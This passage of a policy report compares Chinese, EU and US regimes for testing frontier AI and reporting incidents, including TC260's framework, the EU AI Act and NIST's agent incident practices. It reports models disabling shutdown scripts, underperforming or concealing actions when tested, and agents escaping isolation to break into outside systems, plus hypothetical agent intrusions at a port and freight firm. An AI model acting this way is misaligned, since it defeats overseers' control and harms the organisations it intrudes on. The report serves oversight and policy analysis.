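- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and edited or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue the task.
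- Some models recognised that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done in order to get a more favourable result.
- In at least one case, a model trying to raise its test score used flaws in its environment to break out of isolation and intrude into real outside systems.

TC260 credits these examples to industry reports and does not claim to have reproduced them, so they show what Chinese standards writers accept as real more than what Chinese testers have found. Even so, the change since 2024 is large. Loss of control was then a speculative ethical problem. Behaviour that could lead to it now appears among the technical defects of models, alongside hallucination and vulnerability to attack, so engineers can be assigned to test for it.

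The examples also weaken the case for relying on tests. If a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do, a good result does not necessarily mean that the model is safe. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. A regulator that looks only at a company's final scores would probably not notice this behaviour.

Version 3.0 also treats agents as a separate subject. TC260 lists failures such as misusing credentials, misreading an instruction or acting on poisoned memory, and warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may launch a cyberattack nobody asked for. An appendix explains how to manage agents, and OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares its method to personnel management: each agent gets an identity and the fewest permissions it needs, a person approves risky actions, and the operator cancels the agent's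 credentials when retiring the agent. These measures are sensible, but they help least with an agent that obtains permissions nobody gave it.

Loss of control is still one item in TC260's very long list of risks. In the same chapter, TC260 counts foreign export controls on chips and software as an AI safety risk, as it did in 2024.

### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety group Concordia AI published a more exact scheme, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It relies mainly on two thresholds for each danger. A yellow line gives early warning that a model may be approaching a dangerous ability, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept.

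The two lines create three zones. Below the yellow line, a developer may release its model as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. Above the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both. This is an if-then commitment, as described earlier, with an explicit buffer between the two lines.

For biological weapons, testers might begin with questions about laboratory work, such as how to correct a failed experiment. A model that does badly stays in the green zone. If it does about as well as a trained biologist, the testers still do not know whether it would help a malicious beginner, who also needs materials, practice and luck, but they can no longer rule that out, so they would place it in the yellow zone. The developer might then filter dangerous questions, limit the full model to vetted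 laboratories and keep the weights private. The model would cross the red line if testers found that, despite these measures, it would give a beginner substantial help towards a working weapon. The hardest judgement is how much evidence to require for that finding.

The two organisations published test results alongside the framework. They tested Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the testers could not rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical weapons. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were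 in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication.

These results were an advance for China, where testers had previously done little work on deception or on biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its methods were converging with British and American ones. AI Frontiers reports both points but judges that Chinese work of this kind remained far less mature than American or British work. The results also describe the models of mid-2025, so the finding that no model was close to the yellow line for cyberattacks is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

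Version 2.0 of the framework came out in July 2026. In the same month, researchers at a Shanghai forum on frontier AI and agents released five pieces of work, including technical tools, grading rules, emergency plans and a survey of the industry, according to 钛媒体's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). One of the forum's three themes was emergency response to agents that go out of control. Chinese researchers are thus beginning to connect testing with emergency response, while the state's own documents still treat them largely as separate subjects.

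CAICT's tests are closer to ordinary commercial use. In 2025 it tested fifteen code-generating models and rated two of them high risk. Such a rating may help a bank decide which programming assistant to buy. It is less useful as an early warning because, unlike a yellow line, it does not by itself call for any action by the developer. CAICT acknowledges in the foreword to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that AI safety is harder to test than conventional network or data security, and that defences are still at an exploratory stage.

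### What companies have promised and published

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to name someone responsible for AI safety and to have specialists attack each model to find weaknesses before releasing or updating it. They also promised to prepare for security incidents in their infrastructure, disclose their safety measures, and study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

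AI Frontiers describes the text as a close match for the commitments that AI developers made in Seoul earlier that year. The text is weaker on the most important point because, unlike the Seoul commitments, it contains no promise to hold a model back. It calls for signatories to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and adopt appropriate measures, but a company could find a serious danger, record it, add a filter and release the model without violating the text.

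Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek was not among them, so it is a little surprising that on 3 December 2026 it published one of the more specific policies by any of the original signatories.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each of them DeepSeek compares an unreleased model with models already in use. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers:

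| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | Further analysis against red lines, safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A sufficient margin below the red lines, written records and committee approval |

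DeepSeek will not release the model if the assessment finds the risk unacceptable. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, product and other teams, and may invite outside experts.

刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek tests every model it plans to release openly, and runs these tests without the filters that protect its online service. This is the right test, because people who download the weights do not get those filters. The company also distinguishes between a model's ability to deceive and its tendency to do so. The distinction is fair, but it offers limited reassurance for open weights, because users can change a downloaded model's tendencies by retraining it.

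Another weakness of the tiers is that they rank a model against its competitors, so a model's tier can fall when a competitor releases something stronger. Suppose a DeepSeek model ranks as L2 for cyberattacks in January. If another company publishes the weights of a more capable model in February, DeepSeek's drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although its abilities have not changed. DeepSeek could reasonably argue that this single release would add little danger, because attackers already have something better. But if every company reasons this way, the least cautious one sets the standard for the rest. Fixed red lines could prevent this, but DeepSeek bases its own mainly on expert judgement and a still-developing international discussion, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026).

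Few other companies seem to publish much. Actualno cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for 3.6 percent of them, or about 31 models. The count gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship, so it may understate how often companies publish results for their most capable models. Companies may also run tests that they don't publish, which outsiders cannot check. Alibaba and Tencent have recently released advanced models with reduced abilities for cyberattack, which suggests that they examine such abilities.

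### Which test result obliges someone to act

Chinese rules on content come fairly close to attaching a consequence to a test result, because a company whose model misses the 90 percent mark in the national standard will have a harder time registering its service. No public rule seems to do the same for dangerous capabilities. If Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a Chinese model had crossed the red line for biological weapons, it could publish the result or contact an official, but the finding would not create a specific duty for the developer to withdraw the model or for any particular agency to order its withdrawal. Officials could probably find a general power to use, but they would have to look for it during the emergency.

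Version 3.0 of TC260's framework partly closes this gap. TC260 wants risks graded by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, with measures to match each grade. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which worked on the framework, describes three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. This would work well if the layers were independent and the regulator knew how to respond to a failure. The system is still incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needs routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Both men were speaking to state media, where officials have little reason to exaggerate such shortcomings (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*,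 2026).

China is closest to binding rules on AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the state economic planner issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* also reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world. A duty to improve detection does not specify what a developer must do after detecting a problem. The new standard could specify this for at least one danger. For example, it could bar the release of any agent that disables its own shutdown script in testing and require the developer to tell the CAC the same day.

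## The European Union's binding duties and the AI Office

The European Union has gone further than China in writing duties about dangerous capabilities into law. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer or have a model withdrawn from the European market.

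### Which models the duties cover

The EU AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. It reserves its stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". *Article 55* uses this term for a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

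Few of these qualities are easy to measure, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would use about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

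Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives two possible grounds, that the model is very capable or that it has a significant impact on the internal market for other reasons.

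A fixed compute threshold captures more models every year as computing gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. But in a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest it. Otherwise the AI Office could spend much of its time on models well behind the frontier.

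Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties, as the news site Arab48 (2026) explains. This matters for Chinese developers, many of which release their weights. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a grace period until August 2027.

### Four duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 sets four duties. The developer must evaluate its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use. It must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". It must also protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattack. Article 55 gives almost no detail on how to do any of this.

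The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. A company that signs the safety and security chapter promises to write a safety framework with several risk tiers and to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached. This forecast could give officials months to prepare for a new danger, though its usefulness depends on the company's candour. Zhang and colleagues list the four risks that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

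The company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It runs quick tests at set points during development, such as after a certain amount of training compute, and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. For security, the Code describes an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Its definition of insider threats includes AI models themselves, so a company has to consider that its own model might copy its weights to another machine.

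Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), X signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed nothing. Meta still has the same four statutory duties for any model with systemic risk, and under Article 55 the Commission assesses whether Meta's own way of complying is adequate. A company that has not signed the Code therefore has more to prove, but it has no fixed deadline for reporting an incident.

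### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Under the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on the kind of harm and is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
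| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A company needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that its model caused the harm. Under the Code, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers less inclined to delay it. But the shortest deadline is twice the 24 hours that California allows when people face imminent danger.

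The first report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also covers what the company has done and what it recommends that the authorities do. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis, with the inputs that produced the harmful behaviour and any safeguards that failed, and related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

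### An incident at a port, day by day

Suppose a software firm uses a commercial AI agent to maintain its software. The agent finds a container terminal's password in a shared folder, logs in and overwrites part of the terminal's booking system. The cranes stop for nine hours until the terminal restores a backup. The terminal's staff find the intrusion the next day, but a week passes before the software firm finds the agent's logs and sends them to the agent's developer, which has signed the Code.

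| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −8 | The agent enters the terminal's system and the cranes stop |
| −7 | The terminal discovers the intrusion and alerts its national cybersecurity authority |
| 0 | The developer reads the logs and recognises its model; the Code's clock starts |
| 2 | First report due if the disruption was serious and irreversible |
| 5 | First report due for a serious cybersecurity breach |
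| 33 | First update due, if the developer reported on day 5 |
| 61 | Second update due |
| 70 | The developer completes its corrective measures, which resolves the incident |
| 130 | Final report due |

The five-day deadline probably applies, because a nine-hour stoppage fixed by restoring a backup is hard to call irreversible. The AI Office might then learn of the event thirteen days after the break-in. The cybersecurity authority would know much sooner, because the EU's NIS 2 Directive on network security requires important operators such as ports to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. But on day −7 neither the terminal nor the authority knows that the intruder was an AI agent, or that other customers are using it.

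The timetable also applies only if the event counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment, but it does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Code does, but under its glossary the Act's definitions take priority. The developer in the earlier freight-company example, whose agent only read files, might therefore not have to report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

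OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that it is unclear which incidents the Act requires companies to report. OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act did require it but may not cover future incidents. OpenAI filed no formal report on an earlier episode in which its agents misused RubyGems, a site for sharing software, a Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adds that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

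### The scientific panel's alerts

Companies file incident reports, mostly after harm has occurred. Article 90 provides a second route for warnings that requires neither a company report nor prior harm. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also do so if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and the Commission has not classified it that way.

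The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the developer. The Commission then informs the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, and may investigate. Suppose a panel member tests a newly published open-weight model and finds that it can guide a beginner through several difficult steps in growing a pathogen. The panel could send an alert that week, before anyone had misused the model, and the Commission could demand the developer's own test results.

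The panel's alerts are closer to early warning than anything in the Code's incident procedure, but the Commission does not have to act on them. The panel also has no direct access to unreleased models, although Article 91 lets it ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer on its behalf. It will therefore find it easiest to issue alerts about models that anyone can examine.

### What the Commission can order

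The Commission's powers range from requesting information to having a model removed from the market. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include source code. The Commission can also require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model under Article 93. These measures are called "requests" in the article, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

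The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives a range of up to 7 percent, but that rate applies to practices the Act bans.

These powers suit an investigation better than an emergency. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, though the Commission can skip this step if the matter is too urgent. A recall has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says that a company can also claim it has shut down the offending model and is using another. He suggests that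 regulators specify other measures, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Cutting access would be more useful against an agent running inside a company, where there is no product to recall.

### How the Commission has used its powers

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office announced 38 more staff and a tool for whistleblowers at the end of July 2026, and that the Commission can interview company employees during an investigation. The drafters of the safety chapter had asked for a whistleblower channel a year earlier. To prepare for enforcement, the office also opened a channel for companies that build on other firms' models and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

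The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers about security, independent external testing and the monitoring of models in use. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they include Chinese companies.

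Some recipients may not have had to answer. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, and Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a request made under Article 91. But Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the similar rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Even so, few companies that sell in Europe would want to start their relationship with a new regulator by refusing.

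In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Her list closely matches the August letters, so she may well have meant those requests and not a second round. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

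The Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty by mid-October, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. It does not appear to have announced a qualified alert, an order or a fine since then. It has done some testing, though perhaps not under Article 92. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU took months to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing after American export-control orders, and that an EU official admitted the problem could recur. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but these will not help if a foreign government prevents a developer from sharing its model.

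Four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate and fine a company, so the absence of penalties is weak evidence that the AI Office is timid. Its staffing and the political consequences of penalties are better reasons to doubt that it will enforce the rules firmly. The office has about 125 staff, while the chapter's drafters endorsed a target of 200 for implementing the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

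### Models that have not yet reached the market

The recent break-ins happened during testing, and it is disputed whether the Act applies at that stage. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company places something on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, warn that current rules leave Europeans unprotected during development.

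The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Article 55 supports this argument because it names development as a source of the risks that companies must reduce. The Code also covers the whole life of a model, including development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the scope of the Act.

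The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a model that escapes from a test can damage a European company as badly as one on sale. But the exclusion in Article 2 is explicit, and a developer facing a large fine would have good reason to invoke it in court. Even on the Commission's reading, the duty depends on an effect in the EU. If an agent escaped in California and broke into a server in Texas, it might expose a flaw that matters to every European user of the developer's models, but it would be unclear whether the AI Office had a case.

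### What the Omnibus postponed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law meant to simplify its digital rules. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These are systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

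The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but not the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk or the Commission's power to enforce them. The Act separately requires companies that sell high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but this requirement will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply. If a hospital's diagnostic software fails because of a flaw in the underlying model, the AI Office will for now depend mainly on the model's developer to learn of the failure and report it.

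### Who would respond to an emergency

Critics can fairly object that although the EU has given itself power over developers, its AI Office does not appear to have a team on call to deal with an AI emergency. The office's staff write guidance, examine documents and test models, and none of the powers described above involves sending anyone to contain an incident.

The EU set out its arrangements for large cyberattacks in a revised plan, the Cyber Blueprint, in June 2025. National computer emergency teams exchange technical information through a standing network. Senior officials from the member states coordinate through a second network, EU-CyCLONe, and the Council can take charge politically in a major crisis. The Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025 added a reserve of private specialists whom governments can call in to help victims. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports both networks and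 runs the reserve.

If the agent from the port example attacked terminals in three countries at once, this system would do much of what the AI Office cannot. The emergency teams could compare traces of the intrusions and warn other ports, and the reserve could help restore the terminals' systems. So the objection is too strong for AI incidents that are cyberattacks.

However, the cyber teams would be helping the victims without stopping the source of the attacks. They would need to know that one model was behind all three attacks, and someone would have to get the developer to cut off the model's access. The AI Office is better placed to do both, because it knows the developers and can receive their reports. But the Code gives a developer up to five days to report a breach. Article 55 also directs reports to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to the national authorities for the AI Act, which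 are often not the cybersecurity authorities. The Commission takes part in EU-CyCLONe, so an official could pass the information on, but a duty to do so within hours would be safer.

The objection is stronger when no network is under attack. If testers found that a model on sale gave usable advice on making a pathogen, the emergency teams would have no intrusion to trace and the reserve would have no damaged system to repair. The EU's civil protection centre works around the clock, but it coordinates help when a disaster strikes or threatens. The AI Office would have to call the developer and ask it to withdraw the model. If the developer refused, the Commission could skip the usual ten working days and demand a withdrawal, but it does not appear to have taken this step against any developer so far.

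## The United States federal government's voluntary approach

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. No general statute lets a federal agency require a developer to test a frontier model, report an AI incident or take a model off the market. The government instead signs testing agreements with companies, collects pledges from them and publishes guidance. It can act forcefully under laws written for other purposes. For example, American export-control orders delayed European officials' testing of Anthropic's Mythos. For most safety work, though, the government relies on companies to take part voluntarily.

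### The AI Action Plan's recommendation

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that the government prepare for AI systems to fail, to limit damage to critical services and infrastructure. Raunak and Cihon (2026), two NIST officials, quote the passage in slides for a NIST workshop. Under the recommendation, officials and companies would add AI to their existing incident-response procedures, and no new emergency service is proposed. NIST is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards, response frameworks and technical capabilities, such as the "fly-away kit", a portable set of equipment that a response team takes to the scene.

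Cybersecurity was a sensible place to start, because many companies already employ people who investigate intrusions at night and at weekends. CISA, the federal agency for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, had also published a playbook for AI developers and their customers on voluntarily sharing information about incidents. But security teams usually look for an intruder, and an AI agent can cause an incident without one. NIST discussed this problem at its workshop on 14 May 2026. On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten "Key Practices" for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST described the practices as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation.

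These documents call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term in official communications. The term covers ordinary AI systems and does not imply that they exceed human ability.

### CAISSI and the NSA's security centre

The order also explains the name of NIST's testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to its official NIST page, the centre is the AI industry's main contact in the federal government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security. According to the page, it will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list does not mention loss of control, although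 CAISSI's work on the Key Practices is almost entirely about it.

CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the centre announced agreements in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on pre-release testing, post-release assessment and joint research. Such agreements let CAISI examine some models before the public can use them. Most Chinese testing institutes and the EU's scientific panel cannot count on this access. But a company that dislikes the results can decline to sign another agreement. CAISI can warn a developer about a dangerous model, but has no power of its own to stop the release.

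The centre can test a model without the developer's permission if the model's weights are public. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Its job includes looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign systems. It has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI at the point of purchase. This may give CAISI more influence than its testing agreements do, since a company that wants federal customers has a commercial reason to accept tests.

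Besides testing models, CAISI represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and works for American dominance of international standards. It therefore defends the same companies whose models it examines. This tension doesn't make its tests wrong, but a foreign government would want to see the methods before relying on a favourable result. The centre also lacks authority under its agreements with companies, because companies may refuse them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the centre's focus on security but said lawmakers still had to give it enough resources and authority.

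The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) helped write the Key Practices and is one of the two bodies to which companies can voluntarily report incidents. It is probably a renamed version of the AI Security Center, which the NSA founded in 2023. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* describes the earlier centre's advice as meant for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else, so guidance for developers is a considerable change. Because SISC is part of an intelligence agency, it should be better able than CAISSI to recognise whether an odd login resembles the work of a foreign government. However, receiving reports does not entitle it to inspect a company's models.

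CAISSI leads only unclassified tests, so classified tests need another arrangement. In August 2026 the White House introduced a classified cybersecurity review for frontier models. The review could affect when a model becomes available and where customers may use it, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Secrecy is reasonable, since published test tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But customers will not know which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass. Critics asked which experts would take part and how a developer could appeal, and warned that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models.

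### Incidents without an attacker

The Key Practices define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. A "control near-miss" is an event in which an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not occur. Frances Green, a lawyer on a task force of NIST's AI Consortium, gives both definitions in a National Law Review commentary.

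Neither definition requires harm. The hypothetical agent that left its practice network and logged in to a freight company's server would very likely have caused a control incident even if it only read files, whereas under the Chinese and European rules its developer might have nothing to report. Because the definition includes the word "implicit", the developer could not excuse the agent by saying that nobody had written a rule about freight companies, though it could still argue that reading a few files was not "significant". If a second barrier had stopped the agent before it left the practice network, the event would probably be a near miss.

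An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, while a control incident originates with an AI system. One event can be both. In the freight example, the freight company would have a cybersecurity incident and the developer would have a control incident. A control incident may also involve no hacking, for example when an agent makes a payment, contacts an outsider or moves machinery without its operator's permission.

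"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. This excludes actions caused by a deliberate backdoor in the model or by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. If the freight company's server contained a planted file telling the agent to copy customer records, the copying would count as instructed, though the agent's earlier escape would not. The distinction is useful for repair because a developer needs to block the attacker's route to the agent after a prompt injection, but needs to find out what in the training or test environment led the agent to act if it acted on its own.

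The definition is much less useful during the first hour, when the developer may see only that the agent is somewhere it should not be. The news site Lebanon24 relays this objection from a specialist at BeyondTrust, an identity security company. Investigators start with an account, its permissions and a record of its actions, and usually cannot tell why the agent acted. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* accepts that two incidents can look alike and still need different investigations. It makes sense to stop the agent first and classify the incident later, and the definition allows this. The harder problem is that a developer unsure of the cause may also be unsure whether it has a control incident to report.

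### The Key Practices from preparation to reporting

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational and staff readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Preserving and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting or shutting down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before a restart |
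| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA singles out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The Key Practices therefore apply most directly to the period before release, which Chinese registration rules largely do not cover and where the EU's authority is disputed.

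The advice on preparation assumes that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings. An operator should give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict its outside connections and be able to stop it quickly. It should watch especially for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. Staff should rehearse incidents, and outside auditors should examine the controls. Senior leaders should approve the risk before a training run, test or deployment begins, although one assessment may cover several runs. Under this advice, the developer in the freight-company example would have assumed that somebody might misconfigure the gateway and added another barrier behind it.

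Detection requires a baseline of permitted behaviour, so the operator first defines where each agent may go and what it may do. Monitoring should cover the model, the software around it, the machines it runs on and the network. The agent must not be able to reach the monitors or alter their logs. The agencies also warn that an agent's output may contain an attack on the system that reads it, so operators should test their monitors against such attacks.

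If something goes wrong, the operator should automatically stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and cancel any credentials they obtained. Shutdown policies should also cover cases where a monitor fails or shows signs of tampering, because a broken monitor can no longer supply proof of misbehaviour. Before making repairs, the company should preserve the model and its environment as far as the investigation requires, along with records of actions that the controls blocked. People should verify the main facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, since a model from the same family might share the fault under investigation.

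To recover, the operator first rebuilds the system from verified copies, then checks that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it, and records what risk remains. Incidents during training need extra care because training rewards whatever behaviour scores well. If developers penalise only the misconduct they notice, the model may learn to conceal it. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect, but they leave developers to work out how to achieve this with each model.

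The developer should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through on its way to another target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. It should meet any legal reporting duties and then voluntarily send CAISSI and SISC details of control incidents and near misses. Where appropriate, it should also disclose publicly "as early as feasible", which gives the company far more discretion than the EU Code's fixed deadlines for reports to officials.

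### Gaps in monitoring, evidence and containment

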